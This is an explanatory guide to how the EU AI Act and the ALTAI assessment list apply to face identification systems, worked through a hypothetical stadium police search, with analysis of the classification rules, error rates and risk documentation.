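# Trustworthiness requirements for biometric identification systems under the EU AI Act and the ALTAI assessment list

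## The Act, the assessment list and how a face search works

Biometric identification means finding out who a person is by comparing their biometric data, such as their face, voice or way of walking, with the data of many people in a database. Biometric verification is the simpler task of checking that a person is who they claim to be. An automatic passport gate, for example, makes a single comparison between the traveller's face and the photo in their passport. Identification starts without a claimed identity, so the system has to search for the face among thousands of records.

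The Act uses the term remote biometric identification when the person takes no active part, typically because a camera films them from a distance. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page divide it by timing. It is "real-time" if capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay, and "post" in all other cases, such as when police search last week's recordings. A search with a short delay still counts as "real-time", so that nobody can avoid the rules by waiting a little.

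Two European texts set out what makes such software trustworthy. Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU AI Act (the Act), is binding law. The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) is a voluntary questionnaire published in July 2020, four years before the Act. Many of the Act's requirements derive from the seven that ALTAI covers, so an organisation that builds or buys a face search system will probably encounter both texts and may easily assume that work on one ensures compliance with the other.

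### The expert group and its seven requirements

ALTAI began with the High-Level Expert Group on AI (the expert group). In June 2018 the European Commission announced in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) that it had appointed 52 people from academia, business and civil society to the group. Some members later left, and people from a reserve list replaced them. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, put the final membership at 50: 23 from industry, 17 from academia and ten from civil society and public bodies. Nearly half the members came from industry, which is relevant when judging how demanding the list is. The group could advise the Commission but had no power to make law.

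Its first large product was the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The group put out a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). On the group's account, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and a system should meet seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can control the system, and it respects their dignity and autonomy.
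- Technical robustness and safety: the system copes with problems, resists tampering and causes as little unintended harm as possible.
- Privacy and data governance: those who build and run the system follow data protection rules and use data of high quality.
- Transparency: people can trace and explain what the system did, its users know its limits, and the people it affects know their rights.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers involve a range of people and avoid unfair bias.
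- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people without undue cost to the environment, and someone watches its long-term effects on society and democracy.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and those responsible report harm, deal openly with trade-offs and offer redress.

Recital 27 of the Act, in the text from the Council of the European Union, explains six of these but names accountability without explaining it. The description of accountability here therefore follows *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's website.

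The Guidelines included a first list of questions, which the group piloted with the kinds of organisation that would have to answer it. More than 350 stakeholders took part between 26 June and 1 December 2019 (European Commission, *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). They filled in an online survey, gave in-depth interviews or shared their experience through the European AI Alliance, a discussion forum. They reported weaknesses in the list's feasibility, content, structure and relation to existing rules. In response, the expert group shortened the list, reduced the overlap between questions and distinguished legal obligations more clearly from recommendations. It presented the final version, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020 (European Commission, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*, 2020).

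### What each text is worth in law

ALTAI is a voluntary self-assessment. An organisation answers questions about its own system, and the web version turns the answers into recommendations and a chart of how well the organisation thinks it meets each requirement. No outsider checks the answers, and the organisation receives no certificate. In *How to complete ALTAI*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI gives no guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. The group says the results serve only to find areas for improvement.

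The Guidelines name lawfulness as one part of trustworthy AI but offer no guidance on it, as the European Commission points out. They assume that organisations already obey the law. A police force could therefore answer every ALTAI question honestly, rate itself highly on all seven requirements and still run searches that the law forbids.

The Act is binding, and its recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles, link it to the expert group. The European Commission's *Recital 7* states that the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. Recital 27 calls the seven principles non-binding and encourages industry, researchers and standards bodies to draw on them. It refers to the Guidelines but does not mention ALTAI.

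*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the law, explains that a recital has no binding force by itself, though courts use it to interpret the articles. So the expert group's work might help a judge decide what an article on human oversight means, but it cannot relieve anyone of the duty in that article. ALTAI answers can still help in preparing the documents that the Act requires, which is the practical reason to fill in the list.

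### Duties follow from purpose

The Act regulates uses of AI more than techniques, so the same face-matching software can be subject to different requirements in a phone and in a police station. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from practices that the Act bans to systems it leaves largely unregulated, though the exact boundaries take some work to determine. It places remote biometric identification among the high-risk uses. A high-risk system may go on the market only if it meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

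The intended purpose is what counts, and the provider sets it. Article 3 defines it as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A careless statement in a brochure can therefore widen the purpose for which the provider is responsible.

A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A police force that commissions a face search system and runs it under its own name is both. According to the law firm Freshfields, providers carry most of the obligations. They have to manage risk and quality, write extensive documentation and carry out the conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that the system meets the requirements.

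The conformity assessment also ties the system to its stated purpose over time. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) interprets the assessment as setting a baseline, which consists of the intended purpose and the requirements for working properly. A "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose, departs from that baseline and requires a new assessment.

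Ferrario finds the Act much less helpful on whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same one. In Ferrario's illustration, a vendor offers two airports face identification systems that share their underlying models and differ mainly in speed and interface. The officials consider them equivalent, but the vendor, who charges more for the faster one, disagrees. Ferrario argues that the Act contains no test of its own that an auditor could use to settle this, and that providers should describe intended purposes precisely enough to test. The argument is conceptual and Ferrario has not tried the proposal on real providers, but the advice seems sound for face searches. An assessor could check a system against the purpose "searching faces from recorded stadium footage, after an incident, against at most 20,000 enrolled people", whereas "supporting public safety" is too vague to check.

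### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (the 2026 amendment), postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The amendment did not delay the bans on certain AI practices, which have been in force since February 2025.

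The legislators gave their reasons in recitals 2 and 40 of the 2026 amendment. Technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the system were all late. Companies would have had to comply without knowing in detail what compliance required, at a cost the legislators thought unjustified. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, shows that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later extended to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both deadlines.

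The Commission wanted to tie the new start date to the readiness of such support, but Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are complete, so a provider who waits for the last standard before starting work is taking a risk.

If a high-risk system reaches the market or enters service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules generally apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, including the police, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Under recital 39 of the 2026 amendment, the date that counts is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market or entered service. A police force that buys an unchanged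 model in 2028 can therefore benefit from the sale of that model to another force in 2027. This rewards providers who launch early, an odd incentive for a safety law, though the 2030 deadline limits how long it can last for police systems.

### A face search, step by step

A hypothetical police force is responsible for a football stadium. It keeps a reference database containing the biometric data of 20,000 known people. After incidents such as assaults or thrown flares, officers take the faces of unknown people from the stadium's recordings and search for them in the database. They run 5,000 searches a season. The person in the recording is enrolled in the database in 100 of these searches, and the correct result for the other 4,900 is no match. The officers cannot tell in advance which kind of search they are running.

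Each search goes through the same stages:

1. Capture. An officer picks a frame from the recording, and the software finds the face, crops it and straightens it. A blurred or half-turned face harms everything that follows.
2. Template. A neural network converts the image into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it so that two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of two different people produce dissimilar ones.
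3. Comparison. The software compares the new template with each of the 20,000 in the database.
4. Similarity score. Every comparison yields a number, say between 0 and 1. Many systems calculate it from the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space: the smaller the angle, the higher the score. It is not a probability. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the two faces belong to one person.
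5. Threshold. The software discards every entry whose score does not exceed a set value.
6. Candidate list. The remaining entries appear in order of score, often with a cap of ten or twenty. The list may be empty.
7. Human decision. An officer looks at the candidates beside the original image and decides whether any of them deserves further investigation.

Before the last stage, the software has established only that some stored faces resemble the one in the recording. Two rates measure its errors. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that fail to return them. If the system returns a stranger instead of the enrolled person, the search counts as a false negative, even though the officer sees a candidate on the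 screen.

In the stadium example, the false positive rate is a fraction of 4,900 searches and the false negative rate is a fraction of the other 100. If a provider quotes a single "accuracy" for all 5,000, that figure doesn't show the two rates separately. A useless system that never returned anyone would still be 98% accurate, because it would be right in 4,900 of the 5,000 searches.

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate by removing strangers who happen to look similar, but it raises the false negative rate by also removing enrolled people whose image was poor. The figures below are invented, but the pattern holds for any face search system.

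| Threshold | False positive identification rate | Searches that wrongly return someone (of 4,900) | False negative identification rate | Enrolled people missed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5% | 245 | 4% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 1% | 49 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 0.1% | about 5 | 25% | 25 |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 gives the police about 240 fewer false leads a season, but they also miss 21 more people they were looking for. Better software or cameras can reduce both false leads and missed people, but with a given system and given images, the police can only choose the threshold. Some investigators prefer to work without one, so that the software always shows the closest faces. Each of the 4,900 searches then produces a list of innocent people, and the officer alone has to reject them.

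The chance of a false match also depends on the size of the database. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.70, comparing two strangers produces a false match only once in two million times. That is an excellent rate for a passport gate, which makes one comparison per traveller. The stadium system makes 20,000 comparisons per search, so its chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)^20,000, or about 1%, the figure in the table. (The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true of faces.) If the police enrolled another 20,000 people and kept the same threshold, the rate would rise to nearly 2%, and the number of false leads would rise from 49 to almost 100.

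## Is the system prohibited, high-risk or neither?

An organisation cannot use its ALTAI result to determine whether its system is high-risk, because the expert group finished ALTAI before EU law had a list of high-risk AI uses. Article 6(2) of the Act classifies systems as high-risk if their intended purpose appears in Annex III. Point 1 of that annex lists remote biometric identification (point 1(a)), biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Neither a good nor a poor ALTAI result changes the classification.

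Annex III covers biometric systems only where other EU or national law permits their use, so classifying a system as high-risk does not make it legal to use. A face search system could meet every requirement in Articles 8 to 15 and still be illegal.

### How identification came to be on the list

The expert group's 2019 Guidelines list the identification and tracking of individuals as one of the group's critical concerns about AI. The group wanted to distinguish identification from tracking, and targeted surveillance from mass surveillance.

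The Commission turned this concern into a plan for regulation in its White Paper on AI of February 2020. According to Biometric Update's *New EU AI strategy puts remote biometric identification in high-risk category*, the Commission drew on the expert group's guidelines to outline requirements for high-risk applications on training data, record-keeping, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, and it also planned specific requirements for remote biometric identification. Most of these topics now have their own article between Articles 8 and 15 of the Act.

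Just before the Commission published its legislative proposal in 2021, 40 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces. The Commission instead proposed to limit live identification by the police to preventing terrorist attacks, finding missing children and dealing with public security emergencies, as Biometric Update's *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules* reported. Other remote identification would be high-risk.

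In *The landscape of facial processing applications*, Hupont and colleagues (2022) rated the risk of 60 real-world applications that process faces, 20 of them for identification, under the proposed Act. The ratings are now of historical interest because legislators later changed the text. But rating each application separately, even when several share a technique, is still the right method.

The final Act kept a narrow ban on live police use and a high-risk class for the rest. Point 1(a) explicitly excludes systems whose sole purpose is verification.

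### A draft guide to the boundaries

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed help with classification. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and companies and campaigners could comment until 23 July. By early December, the Commission had apparently not adopted a final version. It has said that it will do so by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance vendor. The classifications below come from the draft, so some could still change.

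Even the final guidelines will not be law, but Secure Privacy points out that the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, will start from them. A provider who classifies a system differently should have written reasons on file.

The provider has to classify the system before selling it or putting it into service, and the classification depends on the intended purpose. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, if a system's documents present it as useful for almost anything and do not consistently limit its use, foreseeable high-risk uses would count as part of its purpose. DIHK's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the response of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, argues that this does not clearly distinguish a purpose from a foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside the purpose. The objection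 has some merit, but a vendor of face-matching software can avoid the problem by naming the permitted searches and excluding all others in the contract, the manual and the brochure.

### Does the system identify people from biometric data?

Software that uses a neural network to turn faces into templates is clearly an AI system, so the first question is whether its data are biometric. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This is wider than the definition in EU data protection law, which also requires that the data allow or confirm unique identification. Biometric data can come from a person's face, iris, voice, gait or typing rhythm.

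In the European Commission's examples, a system that follows a person by their red scarf or looks for a number plate does not use biometric data, so it falls outside point 1(a) of Annex III. Thermal cameras that count passengers are also outside this point because they detect only that somebody is there. The Commission also excludes comparisons of dead people's faces or DNA.

The next question is whether the system identifies people or only verifies a claim. Article 3(41) sets three conditions for a remote biometric identification system:

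- Its purpose is biometric identification.
- The person takes no active part, typically because they are at a distance.
- It compares the person's biometric data with those in a reference database.

The comparison has to cover every biometric record in the database, whether those records belong to one person or many. The European Commission counts a match as identification even if it doesn't produce a name, for example when an unknown man's face matches an unnamed record from an earlier offence.

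Point 1(a) excludes verification, so an ordinary passport gate is not high-risk under that point. If the gate compares the traveller's face with a criminal database at the same time, the Commission considers the system remote biometric identification. A provider therefore has to look at every comparison the software makes when classifying the system.

### Does the person take an active part?

Remote identification typically happens at a distance, but the legal test is whether people are actively involved. According to the European Commission, they have to participate, for example by consciously presenting themselves in front of a sensor whose position encourages this, and knowing about the system is not enough. A metro passenger who walks up to a biometric ticket barrier is actively involved, but one filmed by a ceiling camera in the same station is not, even if the operator puts up signs.

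The test for whether a system is remote applies to voices and movements as well as faces. A microphone that samples the voice of someone who happens to be speaking can be remote, and so can software that recognises someone by their typing rhythm as they write a fraudulent message. A police body camera is remote if an officer uses it to film a demonstration with hundreds of participants, even if the officer is standing beside them.

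A person can be actively involved without consenting. In one of the draft's examples, officers photograph a suspect in custody and compare the photo with a database of biometric templates. The Commission says this search is not remote because the suspect is actively involved, but a suspect under arrest can hardly avoid being photographed. In the stadium example, the same software could run the same search against the same 20,000 people, and only the origin of the photo would differ. A custody photo is usually sharper than a frame from a recording, which should mean fewer errors, but a false match from either can harm an innocent person in the database.

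### When is a remote system prohibited?

Some remote identification is illegal, which makes the high-risk requirements irrelevant to it. Dallmeier's *New EU guidelines on prohibited AI practices under the EU AI Act*, a summary from a security camera maker, quotes the ban in Article 5(1)(h). With some exceptions, nobody may use remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces if it works in "real-time". Freshfields notes that the ban applies only when all of these elements are present.

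Under Article 3, "publicly accessible" spaces include privately owned places that an undetermined number of people can enter, even if they must first meet a condition such as buying a ticket. A football stadium is therefore publicly accessible on match days.

The exceptions cover uses that are strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- to search for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
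- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine terrorist threat
- to find or identify someone suspected of a serious crime listed in Annex II of the Act.

Annex II includes murder and grievous bodily injury. Some assaults in a stadium might be that serious, but throwing a flare normally would not be. Even when a use falls under an exception, it needs authorisation and the system remains high-risk.

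The ban applies to use, so a company may sell the police a system capable of live searches if the system meets the high-risk requirements. The police break the law if they run it live when no exception applies. Article 5(1)(h) does not apply to a football club that runs live face recognition for its own purposes, because the club is not engaged in law enforcement. The club's system is still high-risk, and data protection law may forbid it.

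The line between real-time and post identification is the least certain of these elements. The Act requires a "significant delay" for post identification but doesn't give a number of minutes. One of the European Commission's own examples is ambiguous. After an armed robbery, investigators run what the Commission calls a "post" search to see whether a known suspect appears in footage from nearby transport hubs "at that moment". The label is right if the phrase refers to the time of the robbery, but if it refers to the time of the search, this looks very much like real-time identification.

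CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, called the distinction between live and retrospective identification arbitrary in a briefing during the negotiations on the Act, according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. One practical reason to treat live use more severely is that the police can stop someone on the spot because of a false match. But a search of old recordings can also reveal where a person has been, going back months. The Act addresses that danger mainly through its high-risk requirements.

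### Can the provider claim an exemption?

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class although its purpose is in Annex III. The system must meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
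- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Such systems are exempt because they are considered not to materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly because the exemption weakens rules that protect fundamental rights.

A face search meets none of the four conditions. It does not improve finished work or review past decisions. It is not a narrow procedural task, because the Commission excludes systems that attach a score or ranking to data relevant to a decision, and a candidate list is such a ranking. It is not preparatory either, because a preparatory system may offer general supporting information, but a candidate list is about the particular person the officer is trying to identify.

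Having an officer make the final decision does not qualify a system for the exemption, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider also cannot split the product into a face detector, a template generator and a ranking module and claim an exemption for each. The Commission treats them as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

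In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), the software industry association BSA asks the Commission to confirm that a tool does not materially influence a decision if its output needs substantive human interpretation. BSA was not writing about biometrics, but an officer has to interpret every candidate list. Taken literally, the proposal could exempt the systems that point 1(a) is meant to cover.

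CDT Europe, by contrast, wants a system that materially influences decisions to stay high-risk even if it appears to meet one of the conditions, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. It also warns that people may rely too heavily on a machine's output while formally remaining responsible. CDT Europe's approach seems better for face searches, because the software has removed nearly all of the 20,000 people in the database from consideration by the time the officer looks at the screen.

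An Annex III system that profiles people cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3) and is always high-risk, even if its task is narrow or preparatory. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. It automates part of the judgement that people are supposed to make under the exemption, which is probably why the legislators allowed no exception.

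A bare comparison of two faces may not be profiling, because it establishes who someone is and evaluates nothing else about them. Adding a score for how likely a spectator is to start a fight would clearly make it profiling. The banks' association AFME argues in its *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-risk AI* (2026) that the rule is too blunt, because some profiling has little effect on people's rights, such as predicting whether a customer prefers to be contacted digitally or by phone. That may be so, but the Commission has little room to make exceptions in its guidelines because the rule uses the word "always".

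Before the system goes on sale or into service, a provider who claims the exemption must document which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The authorities can check the claim and fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the requirements.

### Similar systems, different answers

The cases below come from the draft and from the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, which repeats many of the draft's examples. "Not high-risk" here means not high-risk under point 1(a). The same system could still fall under another point of Annex III, such as point 6 on law enforcement.

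| System | Result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling cameras film a stadium, and someone searches the faces in a database after an incident | High-risk | Spectators take no active part |
| A camera at the stadium gate looks for people on a list of banned visitors | Not high-risk | Visitors step in front of the camera to get in |
| Software compares a recorded voice with a database of known voiceprints | High-risk | The speaker takes no active part |
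| A reverse image search compares a photo with indexed pictures from the internet | High-risk | The index serves as a reference database |
| A phone unlocks when it recognises its owner | Not high-risk | The phone only verifies a claimed identity |
| Software groups the faces in footage from one crime scene | Not high-risk | It uses no outside database and establishes no identity |

Classifying a system comes before checking whether it is legal and does not replace that check. For example, the reverse image search is high-risk because of its index, but a separate ban in the Act applies if somebody built that index by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet.

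Grouping faces within footage of one crime scene is the hardest case to classify. Suppose the stadium police want to find every appearance of one unknown man in the recordings of a fight. The software may well compare faces to do this, but the European Commission excludes this use because the police use only material directly linked to the scene and do not match anyone against an external database. The exclusion ends once they search for the man's face among the 20,000 enrolled people.

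In another example from the European Commission's draft, the police extract a kidnapper's face from a witness's video and look for it in footage from other cameras along the suspected escape route. The draft calls this a post remote biometric identification search, even though the police still do not know who the man is. A search that begins in one stand might therefore change class as it spreads to the car park and the tram stop. The draft gives no rule for where the scene of a crime ends, and the final version should include one.

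### The dispute over active involvement

Active involvement can also take a system outside the ban in Article 5(1)(h), which uses the same definition of remote identification. In one of the draft's examples, a public authority fences off part of a city square for a major event and checks faces against a watchlist of terrorism suspects. Notices announce the check, and each visitor has to stand in a marked zone and face the scanner. The European Commission considers these visitors actively involved, so the system is not remote under the Act's definition, and neither the ban nor point 1(a) applies.

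Digital rights groups raised this danger before the draft existed. *Remote biometric identification*, which the European Digital Rights network (EDRi) wrote during the negotiations on the Act, described the meaning of "remote" as a point of confusion. Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally* reports EDRi's warning that providers speak of "authentication" when their systems identify people, and that this was spreading through schemes in which people enrol in advance to travel or enter venues. In January 2025 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch added that the police must not be able to satisfy the test by placing posters or flyers in the area under surveillance. The draft agrees with AlgorithmWatch about posters but does not settle EDRi's concern.

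The draft's "smart corridor" is a good example of what EDRi had in mind. Cameras film people from several angles as they walk through a passage towards a concert or stadium. The system recognises registered visitors and lets them walk through without stopping, while security staff or automatic doors deal with the others. The European Commission treats registered visitors as active participants. But the system has to capture a person's face and compare it with the database to tell that they are unregistered, and unregistered visitors have not agreed to this. The Commission does not explain why they are active participants too.

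Recital 17 of the Act justifies the special treatment of remote systems partly by their ability to process the data of many people without their active involvement. The stadium gate might compare 30,000 spectators with a list of banned visitors on a single match day, six times the number of searches that the police in the stadium example run in a season. Yet point 1(a) would cover the police searches but not the gate. Excluding the gate is also hard to reconcile with the draft's treatment of the passport gate, where a hidden comparison with a criminal database counts as remote even though the traveller has stepped up to the camera. Perhaps the difference is that the visitor to the stadium knows what the check is for, in which case the Commission should say so.

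A wider reading would also cause problems, because it could classify as high-risk the systems that let registered employees into power stations, ports and offices when they look into a camera. Few people would put those in the same class as cameras that search a crowd, and the assumption in recital 17 is that such checks have only a minor impact on people's rights. Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups already say the draft covers too many systems. DIHK calls the biometric part overly broad, although its example is emotion recognition in call centres.

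The Commission could keep office doors out of the high-risk class without excluding every watchlist, for example by counting people as actively involved only in a search for their own enrolled record. That would cover an employee who registered for a door, but not a visitor whom the system compares with a list of suspects. The Act does not state this rule, so until the guidelines are final, a provider of a gate system with a watchlist should treat "not high-risk" as provisional.

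### Classifying the stadium example

The police system is a remote biometric identification system because it identifies spectators recorded at a match by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, and the spectators take no active part in the identification.

The system is used for law enforcement in a publicly accessible space, so only the timing of its searches keeps it outside the ban on real-time identification in Article 5(1)(h). The officers search recordings after an incident. If they searched at half-time, to catch a man before he left his seat, the search would be close to real-time and would need one of the exceptions. It is less likely to count as real-time if they wait until the crowd has gone home, though the Act sets no delay that is guaranteed to be long enough.

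No exemption applies, because the system ranks possible matches for an officer deciding whom to investigate. The system is therefore high-risk under Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 1(a). The draft gives almost the same example, with cameras in the walls or ceiling of a stadium and a database search after an incident, and also classifies the system as high-risk.

This answer holds only for the purpose the police have set. They should write "recorded footage" and "after an incident" into the intended purpose, and make sure the software cannot run a live search by default. If they later connect it to the live cameras or move it to the gate, they will have to ask all these questions again.

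## Answering the assessment list and building the risk file

The stadium system is high-risk, so its provider must manage its risks under Article 9 of the Act and document how. The provider can conveniently do the documentation in a risk file, which lists each risk, the measures against it and the risk that remains. ALTAI is a good source of entries, because a question the team cannot answer well often points to a risk that nobody has dealt with.

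### Who answers, and what comes out

The High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends that a mixed team complete the list. Its instructions name designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, the staff who will use the system, lawyers or compliance officers, and management. For the stadium system, the team should include an engineer from the company that supplies the face-matching software, whoever maintains the reference database, an officer who runs searches, the force's data protection lawyer and a senior officer who can pay for changes. None of them is likely to be the subject of a search, so the force should also invite somebody from a supporters' association.

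The supplier's engineer may be the hardest person to involve in answering the list. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026) applied the list to a product recommender that a Norwegian marketplace for used goods had bought ready-made. The marketplace's senior staff could not answer several questions about how the recommender worked. A police force that buys its matching software will have the same problem unless the contract requires the supplier to answer such questions.

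The team should first agree on what it is assessing. Questions about human oversight make little sense for the matching software alone, so the assessment should cover everything from the choice of a frame to the officer's decision.

Counts of the questions differ because many have follow-ups. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* counts 63. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, use a numbering with 69 main questions, 21 of them on technical robustness and safety. The web tool selects some questions according to earlier answers, and it marks them by colour:

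- White questions collect facts about the system, such as whether it guides decisions that affect people.
- Blue questions are about what the organisation has done, and the answers can trigger recommendations.
- Red questions let the team rate how well it meets a requirement, from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate").

*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* points out that a bare yes or no is not enough, because the team also has to justify why it chose one safeguard over another. That reason is worth writing next to each answer, along with the name of a supporting document.

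The tool finishes by drawing a radar chart with seven axes, one for each requirement. A better self-assessment puts the line further from the centre. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers have not published how each answer contributes to the scores. Nobody outside the project can therefore check how the tool produces the chart.

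The tool's recommendations may also not match the scores in its diagram. Rajamäki and colleagues applied the tool to three health projects. Robustness scored worst overall, yet two of the projects received no recommendations on it. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes a factory project in which human oversight and societal well-being scored lower than the other requirements, but the tool made no recommendations on either. The most likely explanation is that the scores depend mainly on the red questions and the recommendations on the blue ones. A requirement may need more work even when the tool makes no recommendations on it.

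### Matching the list to the Act

The pairing below is approximate. The documents in the last column are adapted for face search from examples that Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026) compiled for medical AI in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*.

| Requirement | ALTAI questions, in brief | Matching article of the Act | Document that would support the answer |
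|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can people stop the system safely? Do those who oversee it have training? | 14 | Procedure for accepting or rejecting candidates; training records |
| Technical robustness and safety | Has anyone simulated an attack? Has the team defined risks and accuracy targets? | 15, and 9 for the risks | Test report with both error rates; report on the simulated attack |
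| Privacy and data governance | Can people flag privacy problems? Does data management follow a standard? | 10 for data quality; data protection law for privacy | Description of the training data; data protection impact assessment |
| Transparency | Can the team trace a result back to its data and explain it to users? | 12 and 13 | Complete log of one search; instructions for use |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Does the team have a procedure to avoid unfair bias? | 10 | Error rates for each group of people |
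| Societal and environmental well-being | Could the system harm the environment, jobs, society or democracy? | None directly; 9 where fundamental rights are at risk | Survey of supporters; yearly count of searches by type of incident; energy figures |
| Accountability | Can outsiders audit the system? Can people obtain redress? | 9, 11 and 17 | Risk file; audit report; complaints procedure |

Anyone who borrows a published mapping should check its article numbers against the final Act. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (Saad, Dias and colleagues, 2026) links ALTAI's oversight questions to Articles 14 and 29. Article 29 contained the duties of users in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final Act puts those duties in Article 26. Article 29 now covers applications to become a notified body, an independent body that checks products.

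ALTAI covers some matters for which Articles 8 to 15 set no requirements, such as energy use and a system's effects on people's jobs. Article 95 leaves environmental sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct. Article 9 covers effects on society only if they put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

The Act also goes further than ALTAI by requiring the provider to carry out a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database, and no ALTAI answer can replace either step. ALTAI partly overlaps with the Act on logs and certificates, since it includes questions about whether the organisation keeps logs and has a security certificate. But under ALTAI the team judges whether its logs are good enough, whereas Article 12 specifies the minimum that the logs of a remote biometric identification system must contain.

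### Societal and environmental well-being

Technical teams tend to neglect this requirement. Borg and colleagues tested ALTAI on a prototype that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians, and judged that none of the questions under this heading applied. They argued that a supplier of one car component has only a marginal effect on society and cannot deal with such questions alone.

Saad and colleagues asked ten developers on a Parkinson's disease project to rate the importance of ALTAI's topics. Accuracy, privacy and reliability were among the topics that averaged between 7.1 and 8.4 out of 10. Impact on work averaged 4.8 and impact on society or democracy 4.7, and the developers considered the environment irrelevant to the project. The low scores are closer to the minimum than they appear, because the developers used a scale from 1 to 3 and the researchers multiplied the ratings by 10/3.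 The lowest possible score was therefore 3.3, and 4.7 corresponds to 1.4 out of 3.

Such a ranking may be understandable for a brake or a medical forecast, though Saad and colleagues warn against accepting it even in those cases. But one of the main objections to a police face search system is its effect on society.

The main concern is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful behaviour because they fear the consequences of being watched. For example, supporters planning to unfurl a banner criticising the police might leave it at home because they know officers can later search the recordings for any face, even though the banner is legal and no officer would have searched for them. Recital 32 of the Act gives a similar reason for restricting live identification, which is that a feeling of constant surveillance can deter people from exercising their freedom of assembly. Searches after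 the match are less immediate, but supporters cannot tell when one will take place, and the risk to them lasts as long as the force keeps the recordings.

Better accuracy does not solve this problem and could make it worse, because people who fear being identified would have more reason to. The problem depends on whom the police may search for and whether supporters can trust them to keep to those limits. The force could therefore publish how many of its 5,000 searches a season concerned assaults, flares or anything else. It could also survey supporters anonymously before the system starts and again a season later, preferably alongside supporters of a club without such a system. Attendance figures alone would be weak evidence, since they also depend on ticket prices and the team's form. The survey should include people who feel safer because of the system, since fewer assaults may attract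 families who used to stay away.

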